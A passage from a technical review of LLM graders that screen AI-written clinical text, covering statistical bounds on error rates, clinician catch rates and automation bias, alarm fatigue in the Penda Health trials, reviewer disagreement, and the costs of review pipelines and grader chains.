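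SCOPE gives a weaker guarantee than the Clopper–Pearson bound but needs fewer labels. It in effect adds one to the number of errors before dividing by the number of accepted verdicts, so no errors in 300 would count as 0.33% instead of 0.99%, and three errors as 1.33% instead of 2.56%. At a 10% limit, its average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%, which suggests that many individual splits exceeded the limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound suits a hospital better because the hospital has only one labelled set, and SCOPE controls only the average over all the sets it might have drawn.

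In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an unsure judge search the web and try again before it withholds a verdict. On one set of difficult questions with a 20% limit, searching raised the share of accepted verdicts from 5% to 74%. Asking the judge to check its verdict without new evidence raised the share only to 7%. This fits the finding from simulated health records that graders improve most when given more of the evidence.

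The method searches many pairs of thresholds, with one threshold for each attempt, and the main results don't correct for that search, which weakens their guarantee. With the correction and a 10% limit, the share of accepted verdicts fell from 63% to 1% on one data set and from 87% to zero on another. At a 5% limit, the corrected method accepted almost nothing on any of the four data sets, even with 1,000 labelled cases. The researchers argue that the correction is much too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and the uncorrected method stayed within its limits in their tests. However, the labels treated as correct came from another LLM, which compared answers with references.

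### When no threshold can meet the limit

If the generator makes too many errors, even a perfect grader has to hold back a large share of its outputs. Kotte gives the minimum. With error prevalence *p* and a limit *a* on the error rate among passed outputs, the grader must flag at least:

(*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

In the Mayo Clinic study, 27.8% of answers were incorrect, as were 3.8% of the answers the grader passed. To reach 3.8%, even a grader that flagged only incorrect answers would have had to flag 25% of all answers. The Mayo grader flagged 29%. For a limit of 1%, the minimum would be 27%. A hospital can calculate this minimum before it calibrates a grader, and if the minimum is more than its clinicians can read, it needs a better generator.

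At low prevalence the minimum is small, about 1% of outputs when 2% are wrong and the limit is 1%. It is then difficult to find the few wrong outputs and prove that the grader has found them. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and limit, with limits of up to 20%, and could certify only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the type of bound.

Part of that low yield comes from using error-rate bounds that also allow for partial credit, which makes them looser than necessary for right-or-wrong labels. If 300 passed outputs contain no errors, the simplest of these bounds gives an upper limit of 7.8% at the usual 95% setting, while the exact Clopper–Pearson bound gives 0.99%. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for teams with right-or-wrong labels.

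More labels can't fix an unclear definition of an error. *NL-PAC* (2026) argues that if a judge's instructions can be read in several ways, some risk can remain no matter how large the sample is. Its test used one small model, so the size of this effect in clinical grading is unknown.

### What a guarantee leaves open in a hospital

When errors are rare, a grader that passes every output can meet a limit on the combined number of wrong passes and wrong fails, even though it misses every error. A clinical team should therefore count only the errors among passed outputs, as in the worked example.

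Even a limit on the share of errors among passed outputs doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a grader can catch only a little over half of those errors and still keep them to about 1% of passed outputs. If a software update then doubles the generator's error rate, roughly twice as many errors will pass, and their share of passed outputs will exceed the limit.

To bound the grader's catch rate, the team must look only at outputs that clinicians labelled wrong. If the grader flags all of 59 such outputs, its catch rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Flagging all of 299 would raise that bound to 99%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, clinicians would have to label about 3,000 random outputs to find 59 errors, and about 15,000 to find 299. Planting errors requires less labelling, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

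The guarantees also count every disagreement with the labels equally, so a team that sets a stricter limit for serious errors has to label those separately, which takes more labels. The recorded error rate also leaves out any errors the team's clinicians miss. If they miss a fifth of the errors among passed outputs, the true rate is 25% higher than the recorded one.

A limit that holds on average may fail for a particular group of patients. If 30 of the 300 error-free outputs were for patients who need an interpreter, the upper bound for that group alone would be 9.5%. For each group where the hospital wants a 1% limit, it needs 299 passed outputs from that group.

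The formulas also assume that cases are independent, but several answers to the same patient may not be. At the Mayo study's ratio of answers to patients, 300 answers would come from only about 26 patients. The team should sample one output per patient or use a method that accounts for clustering by patient.

Finally, future outputs have to resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from some chat models and tested them on answers from others, and still reached their target in more than 90% of runs. Kotte made larger changes, such as moving from one collection of text to another, and the fixed thresholds broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A new version of the same generator may be closer to the change Jung and colleagues tested, but the hospital can't know without labelling some of the new version's outputs. Badshah and colleagues require recalibration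 whenever the task, generator or judge changes.

Adjusting the threshold during use doesn't always keep the rate within the limit. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it receives correct labels only for the outputs it releases. Hospitals usually have the opposite gap, because clinicians label only the flagged outputs. A hospital in that position can't measure the rate it is trying to limit until it audits a sample of passed outputs.

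### Calibrating a test before release

A developer who wants to know only how often a generator errs doesn't need a threshold that is safe for patients. It is enough to know the grader's own error rates and correct for them. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the earlier formula for the referral rate can be rearranged to give the prevalence:

*p* = (referral rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

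The invented grader from the first table flags 11.4% of replies. Its catch rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% give the correct prevalence estimate of 2%. If a small labelled set had put the false alarm rate at 9%, the estimate would have been 3.4%, and at 11% it would have been 0.6%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates on a small labelled set, applies them to a large unlabelled one, and allows for the uncertainty in those rates when testing whether the generator's error rate is below a limit. This controls the chance of approving a generator that should have failed.

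### Learning to defer

The methods described so far treat the human label as the truth. Learning to defer, an older approach, also allows for human mistakes and sends a case to a person only if the person is likely to do better than the software.

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023 and which worked alongside existing AI systems that read medical images. It learned from past cases that had an AI score, a clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. Where the AI's score fell in a range in which clinicians had been right more often than the AI, CoDoC left the decision to the clinician. It produced 25% fewer false positives on stored British breast screening data than two human readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

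Work on language models has since focused on what happens before a case reaches a person. Jung and colleagues pass uncertain cases from cheap models to expensive ones, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adds a web search. Neither method includes the person's error rate. Zhou and Li assume in their best-case estimate that people resolve every referred message correctly, but warn that real reviewers may not.

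A threshold based only on the risk of error can send clinicians the wrong outputs, because it ignores how often they would recognise the errors. Suppose a hospital has time to review 100 more outputs and can draw them from one of two groups. In the first, 4% of outputs are wrong and clinicians recognise 90% of the errors, so the review would stop 3.6 errors. In the second, 6% are wrong, but the errors are missing facts and clinicians notice only 30% of them, so the review would stop 1.8. The threshold would send clinicians the second group, while a rule trained on their past decisions would send the first.

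CoDoC could learn such a rule because its data contained a clinician's reading and a confirmed diagnosis for every image. Hospitals rarely have anything similar for AI-written messages and notes. They would need clinicians to review a sample of outputs in which other experts had already identified the errors.

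## How reliably clinicians adjudicate flagged outputs

A flag protects the patient only if the clinician who reads the output recognises the error. In the studies closest to this task, clinicians missed between about a fifth and three-quarters of the errors in AI-written text, depending on the kind of error. In most of these studies, nobody told the clinicians which texts were suspect, so the results better estimate how many errors clinicians catch when they read every output than how many they catch in flagged outputs.

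### Errors that clinicians leave in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the reply. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. With only four faulty drafts, that figure depends heavily on how subtle the errors were. The physicians also didn't know the patients, and no real patient was at risk.

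*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department that looked at errors a language model made on its own. The trial compared 58 documents drafted by the model with 59 that doctors assembled from standard templates. Doctors removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). The samples are small, but the confidence intervals, about 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, don't overlap.

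The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. But if the doctor wrote "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the model wrote "normal bowel sounds", the sentence still reads like something the doctor might have written. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies that remained in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

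Clinicians can also make a good draft worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 cases. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, versus 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The loss was small, but some edits evidently removed useful information, and the formula for escaped errors assumes that clinicians' corrections are right.

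### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

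Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8 to 20. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Training did not prevent the bias, but it may have reduced it, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group.

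Experience seems to help, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
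|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An adjudicator knows from the flag that the output may be wrong, which should make them less likely to defer to the generator's text. But they may also defer to the grader, and look only for the problem it flagged or stop checking once that problem turns out to be harmless.

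### How often there is something to find

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced most of this effect to a change in how readily people report a target. When targets are common, people find a larger share of them but also raise more false alarms.

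The effect also occurs in clinicians. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them cancers, they missed 12%. Part of the improvement may come from knowing that the session was a test. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003) found no significant effect on readers of chest images when the share of abnormal cases varied between 2% and 28%. However, it measured how well readers separated normal from abnormal images overall, which could stay the same even if they became more or less willing to report an abnormality.

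A grader raises the frequency of errors in much the same way. In the first table, 2% of all replies are wrong, compared with 14% of those the grader flags, which is close to the step from 1% to 10% in the tool experiment. If clinicians improved as much as the volunteers did, they would catch 84% of the errors they reviewed instead of 70%. With a grader that catches 80% of errors, the grader and clinicians together would catch 67%, slightly fewer than clinicians who read everything. With the Mayo Clinic grader, which catches 90.2%, they would catch 76%. Filtering can therefore make up for the grader's misses, but only if the grader catches enough errors and clinicians respond to text as the volunteers responded to pictures.

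That second condition is doubtful. Neither experiment used text, and searching a picture for a tool is a different task from checking a paragraph against a patient's record, where the reader has to know or look up the right answer. Errors were already common in the study of patient messages, where four of 18 drafts were faulty, yet physicians missed most of the errors.

### False alarms and the Penda clinics

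Clinicians can also stop paying attention to flags when most are false alarms. In the example with 114 flags, 98 are false alarms, so a clinician who approves every reply without reading it is right about six times out of seven. Hospitals have long experience of this problem, known as alarm fatigue, with software that warns about drug doses and interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reports that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, but a clinician who overrides nearly every alert has little reason to read the next one carefully.

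The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to flags from a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its software, AI Consult, checks clinicians' own notes and decisions rather than AI-written text. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, GPT-4o reviews the record and returns one of three signals. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

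*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required a drastic change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs. The team also found that acknowledging one alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which produced a series of pointless pop-ups.

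Penda then showed the alerts to about half of its clinicians and ran the software silently for the rest, logging the alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Towards the end of the study, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved began leaving more unresolved again, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest.

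Not every unresolved alert was a mistake. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the software, rated a sample of the visits:

| Final signal for that part of the visit | Diagnosis judged wrong or poor | Treatment judged wrong or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The signals track quality, but physicians found more than half of the diagnoses left in red acceptable and a third of the treatments marked green unacceptable. For the choice of tests, the colours made no difference. It was therefore sensible for clinicians to dismiss some red alerts, but not to rely on green signals.

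Clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in this study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. A later randomised trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes. It analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers, who are mid-level practitioners with three years of training. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians saw the alerts and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

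Most of the advice was sound in the 1,000 red-alert cases that experts reviewed, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice in only 232, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed it to some extent. Perhaps they skipped the important change after making an easier one. A hospital that counts how often clinicians act on a flag could easily overestimate how many problems they fix.

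The weak effect may be partly because the trial, unlike the earlier study, added no incentives to use the advice. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may not measurably change outcomes within two weeks. The experts did find the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate in the group with alerts. On this evidence, flags can improve clinicians' work, but a benefit to patients remains unproven.

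### What the adjudicator should see

The adjudicator needs the source material next to the output. In the discharge trial, a doctor could have caught a wrong expansion only by looking up the original shorthand and comparing the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. For the blood-thinner reply, the screen should show the surgical team's instruction to stop the drug three days before the operation, rather than a link to the whole record.

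It is less clear whether clinicians should see the grader's score and reason. A reason such as "the instructions say three days" shows them where to look. This matters most for omissions, such as a missing allergy, which a reader can't notice from the text alone. But the same review finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

A recent trial gives some support for showing a score. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the Pakistani experiment with 72 physicians and six cases. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating, based on the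 average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This study is the closest test of showing clinicians a grader's verdict, but it combined two kinds of information, so the benefit could come from either. The average result also doesn't show what happens when the rating is wrong. A green light on a faulty recommendation might make physicians less careful than no light, as the wrong suggestions did in the mammogram experiment.

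Clinicians in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes accepted nearly all the possible errors that the researchers showed them, even those the software had rejected. Anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first opinion one sees, may explain this. It is also a reason to show clinicians the output and its source before the grader's verdict.

A sensible design has three steps:

1. The clinician reads the output beside the relevant part of the record and chooses to approve, correct or withhold it.
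2. The screen then shows the grader's reason, and the clinician can change that decision.
3. The system stores both decisions.

The clinician still knows that the grader flagged the output, so the first decision isn't fully independent. But comparing the stored decisions would show how often the grader's reason helped clinicians find an error they had missed, and how often it led them to abandon a correct judgement. Reading in two steps takes longer, so a hospital might reserve it for drug doses and other outputs where a mistake could do serious harm.

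Clinicians' opinions can also anchor models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of language models 61 published diagnostic cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. The models were diagnosing rather than grading, but a clinician's opinion would probably influence a grader too. If a hospital runs the grader again on a corrected reply, it should leave the clinician's comments out of the prompt, because the second verdict may otherwise repeat them.

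### When clinicians disagree

Careful clinicians often disagree about whether an output is wrong. Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate 1,387 of the Penda visits, after training them with agreed examples. Their ratings on a five-point scale fell within one point of each other for 66% to 78% of visits, depending on the part of the visit. Kappa for whether there was an error at all was only 0.22 to 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.32 between clinicians in the Rwandan study.

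GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another. For errors in history-taking, kappa with the physicians was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with only 0.26 between two physicians. The benefit from the alerts was also larger when the models graded the notes. By GPT-4.1's grading, the alerts reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' grading. Random mistakes by the physicians could have hidden part of a real benefit. But the alerts came from GPT-4o, and models from the same company may favour notes that clinicians had revised in response to its alerts.

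Disagreement matters most when clinicians' judgements serve as the reference standard, because a reader's mistakes then count as the grader's. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. If one reader labels all the replies, misses 20% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the acceptable replies, that reader will label 16 real errors and about 20 acceptable replies as wrong. The grader flags most of the real errors but few of the acceptable replies, so it appears to miss more than half of the replies the reader labelled wrong.

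| Who labels the replies | Replies labelled wrong | Of those, flagged by the grader | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader who makes no mistakes | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| One reader | 35.6 | 14.8 | 41% |
| Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements | 19.1 | 14.5 | 76% |

The last row assumes three equally good readers who make independent mistakes. Most of the gain comes from removing false rejections, since two readers seldom wrongly reject the same acceptable reply. The third reader would read only about 45 of the 1,000 replies. The Mayo Clinic study used a similar arrangement.

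Panels don't help with mistakes that all their members make. If every reader overlooks wrong expansions of abbreviations, the panel will rate those outputs acceptable, and a grader that catches the errors will appear to raise false alarms. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software that extracted quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of the software's disagreements with human reviewers turned out to be the humans' mistakes. The paper recommends adjudicating such disagreements instead of assuming that the human is right.

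Clinicians who set a reference standard should never see the grader's verdicts, because seeing them can inflate the grader's apparent catch rate. Suppose there are 20 errors, of which the grader flagged 16 and passed four. If clinicians who see the verdicts recognise 90% of the flagged errors but only 30% of the passed ones, they will find, on average, 14.4 flagged errors and 1.2 passed ones. The grader's catch rate will then appear to be 92% instead of 80%, even if the clinicians reject no acceptable replies.

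Live adjudication needs a different rule. If two clinicians each independently catch 70% of flagged errors, at least one of them will catch 91%. If a third clinician settles disagreements, that falls to 78%, because the third will sometimes side with the colleague who missed the error. For outputs that could seriously harm a patient, it is safer to hold the output if either clinician objects. However, this delays acceptable outputs more often and requires two clinicians to read each output instead of one.

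### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Hospitals can easily record how often clinicians edit AI drafts, but Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a low edit rate can mean either that the drafts are good or that clinicians aren't checking them. For example, if clinicians correct eight of 114 flagged replies, the edit rate is 7% whether those eight were the only wrong replies or 16 were wrong and the clinicians missed half.

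A high edit rate doesn't prove careful checking either, because many edits change only tone or layout. In the discharge trial, doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place.

Approval rates also don't measure how many errors clinicians overlook. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors assessed summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They approved 92% of the AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinician-written ones. This is good evidence that the doctors found the AI summaries acceptable, and blinding rules out a simple preference for AI. But fluent writing may have made the doctors more likely to approve the AI summaries.

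A hospital can't tell which explanation applies until it knows where the errors are. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to see which errors survived review, but independent readers would have to find the errors first. Very short review times can give an early warning, since nobody can check a two-page summary against a record in five seconds, but a long review time may only mean that the clinician was interrupted.

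The hospital can also plant known errors in the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients or records. If clinicians catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted errors should include omissions and wrong abbreviations as well as obvious inventions, or the measured catch rate will be too high. They should also be rare enough that clinicians don't become more alert than usual, so a small department may need months to get through 50.

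## What the pipeline costs and saves

A hospital that adds a grader spends less on clinician review but misses some errors that clinicians would have caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of grading, the cost of a clinician's review and the harm a missed error causes.

### The cost of one output

Let *g* be the cost of grading one output, *v* the cost of one clinician review and *L* the cost assigned to the harm from one escaped error. Combined with the earlier formulas for the referral rate and escaped errors, these give the expected cost of an output:

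cost = *g* + [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]*v* + *p*(1 − *ch*)*L*

The false alarm rate *f* has a large effect here because most outputs are acceptable. If errors differ in severity, the hospital calculates the last term separately for each severity level and adds the results.

The same quantities determine whether one particular output is worth a clinician's time. A review costs *v* whatever the clinician finds, but it prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the clinician notices. If *e* is the probability that the output is wrong, the hospital should refer it when:

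*e* × *h* × *L* > *v*

Suppose a review costs $25 and clinicians catch 80% of the errors they see. If a wrong reply about a blood thinner does $20,000 of harm on average, the hospital should send clinicians any such reply with more than a 0.16% chance of being wrong. If a wrong reply about parking does $50 of harm, the hospital should send it for review only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 62.5%.

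This rule needs the probability that an output is wrong, whereas a threshold set from labelled cases needs only a ranking. The hospital can estimate that probability from the share of wrong outputs in each band of scores. In the earlier calibration example, 150 outputs scored between the thresholds of 30 and 40, and two of them were wrong. Reviewing that band costs $3,750 and stops 1.6 errors on average, or about $2,340 per error stopped, so it is worth doing if an escaped error costs more than that.

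### Why the safety limit comes first

If the hospital in that example values an escaped error at $2,000, under the cost rule it would stop reviewing the band and raise the threshold to 40. But the upper bound on the error rate among passed outputs would then be 1.07%, above the hospital's 1% limit. The hospital should therefore keep the threshold at 30, even though this costs a net $550 per 1,000 outputs.

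One reason is that *L* is mostly guesswork. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a hospital that wants a lenient threshold can usually find a value that justifies it. An average can also hide a rare death among many trivial mistakes. And the hospital keeps the savings, while patients bear most of the harm.

The rule can also reduce reviews for the wrong reasons. If clinicians' pay doubles, the probability of error needed to trigger a review also doubles, although the risk to patients hasn't changed. If tired clinicians start catching 40% of errors instead of 80%, each review becomes less valuable, so the hospital would refer fewer outputs just when its patients are less well protected.

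The hospital should therefore choose the cheapest threshold that meets the safety limit. That threshold will sometimes be stricter than the limit requires. If each escaped error costs $10,000, lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 saves money, because the extra reviews cost about $3,125 for each error they stop.

### Measured times and prices

The best-known timings come from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which also reported the 0.818 intraclass correlation mentioned earlier. Physicians at the University of Wisconsin took about 600 seconds to score each AI summary of a patient's records on nine attributes, such as accuracy and thoroughness. OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary.

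However, the correlation compares the median of seven physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of the grader. A hospital that wants that level of agreement should budget for seven runs, or about 35 cents per summary. Having several models discuss each summary cost more and produced scores that agreed less with the physicians' scores, with a correlation of 0.768.

In Rwanda, a rating from the most expensive automated judge cost about 1/75 as much as a human rating. Williams and colleagues found that grading in Kinyarwanda cost 3.6% to 11.2% more than in English, which hardly affects that comparison.

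*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same service, estimated the cost of human checking across Rwanda, which has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 that evaluators received per assessment. The most expensive judge could grade the same answers, about 14 million of them, for roughly $1.7 million. But if it referred 7% of them to clinicians at the full $9.17, the reviews would add about $9 million, so clinician time would still be the largest cost.

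*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from routine work, although for reports written by radiologists rather than AI. DeepSeek-R1 checked 800 consecutive emergency reports and flagged 207, of which 117 (56.5%) contained real errors. In an earlier test, where half the reports contained planted errors, 91.5% of its alerts were correct. A department that planned from the test result would have expected to review about 128 flagged reports to find the 117 with errors, rather than 207.

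Radiologists took 109 to 193 seconds to check a report in the timed test. At that speed, they would need 6 to 11 hours for the 207 flagged reports and 24 to 43 hours for all 800. Of the 90 false alarms, 17 led to improvements such as a fuller summary of the findings. It is unclear how many errors the department would have accepted in return for the time saved. The study's error rate of 14.6% is the 117 errors the model found divided by 800, so it leaves out any that the model missed.

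DeepSeek-R1 took 92 seconds per report, or about 81 with worked examples in its prompt. Grok3 took about 9 seconds with the same examples but found only 56% of the planted errors, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-R1. An extra minute of computing costs little, but the delay may matter to an emergency department waiting for the report.

Clinicians spend review time correcting the text as well as reading it. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and found mixed effects on clinicians' time. In one study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but AI-drafted conclusions took longer to edit. A hospital should therefore time each review from when the clinician opens the output to when they sign it off.

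### A monthly budget

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 2% are wrong. Each review costs $25 (ten minutes at $150 an hour), and clinicians catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they review. The grader has the 90.2% catch rate and 5.4% false alarm rate that Collaco and colleagues measured for it at the Mayo Clinic. The table leaves out grading and audit costs for now.

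| | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors that escape | Saving per extra escaped error, compared with full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review everything | 10,000 | $250,000 | 40 | – |
| Grader with the Mayo rates | 708 | $17,700 | 56 | $14,800 |
| Nobody reviews anything | 0 | $0 | 200 | $1,560 |

Compared with full review, the grader saves about $232,300 a month but lets through about 16 more errors. Full review is the better choice only if stopping each of those extra errors is worth more than $14,800. The first 708 reviews cost about $123 for each error they stop. The other 9,292 cost far more per error because only about one in 470 of those outputs is wrong.

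The study's confidence interval for the grader's catch rate runs from 87% to 93%. At 87%, about 21 more errors would escape than under full review, and the pipeline would save about $11,000 for each one. At 93%, about 11 more would escape, and the saving would be about $21,000 for each. If clinicians caught 89% of flagged errors because they had fewer outputs to read, no more errors would escape than under full review.

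The saving also depends on what the hospital does now. Clinicians may skim each of the 10,000 monthly outputs for a minute, at a cost of $25,000. Replacing that with careful review of the flagged outputs would save only $7,300. But if skimming catches 40% of errors, clinicians now miss 120 a month, and the grader would more than halve the number of missed errors.

### A grader that flags far more

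If the same hospital used a grader that flagged 44% of outputs, as Afrasyab's judge did in its first test, it would pay $110,000 a month for 4,400 reviews. This is $140,000 less than full review, and no additional errors would escape if the grader caught every error.

Compared with the Mayo grader, it would cost $92,300 more and stop about 16 more errors, or roughly $5,900 per additional error stopped. It would be the better choice if an escaped error costs more than that. If it caught only 90.2% of errors, it would stop no more than the Mayo grader despite the extra cost.

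The evidence doesn't show which case applies. The judge caught every unsafe answer, but there were only about eight, so its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. At that rate, about 50 more errors would be missed than under full review, three times the increase with the Mayo grader.

Staffing would also be harder. At ten minutes each, 4,400 reviews take 733 hours a month, which requires between four and five full-time clinicians. The Mayo grader's 708 reviews take 118 hours, which one clinician could manage.

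### Chains of graders

A hospital can reduce the cost of grading by having a cheap grader score every output first. If that grader's confidence is above a set level, its score is final. Otherwise, a stronger, more expensive grader regrades the output.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested such chains with an unusually cheap first stage, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The paper compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of human judgements. One set came from HealthBench, and the others covered subjects such as chemistry answers, essays and general conversation. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long, but were usually not significantly more accurate.

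When the LLM judges graded one criterion at a time, a chain starting with Jev could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets, and a chain starting with the Decider could do so on six. Grading the whole rubric at once made the LLM judges cheaper, and a chain could then match the best one for less than half its cost on only four sets. The saving also varied with the first stage. On HealthBench, the matching chain cost 16% as much as the best LLM judge when it started with Jev, but 97% as much when it started with the Decider.

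Chains did little to improve accuracy. With each vendor's faster, cheaper LLM judges as the second stage, the best chain beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even when the confidence level was chosen with hindsight. A chain can be more accurate than its second grader only on outputs where the first grader is confident and right and the second would have been wrong. Few outputs fit that description with Jev, because the graders made the same mistakes. On the seven sets that mainly used graded scales, the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors. They would have repeated about 50% if their mistakes had been independent of Jev's. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

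Confident errors are the most dangerous in a clinical chain because they never reach the stronger grader. Given the high repeat rates, that grader would probably have missed many of them anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy rather than catch rates, and HealthBench was their only medical dataset, so a hospital would need to measure the catch rate of its whole chain.

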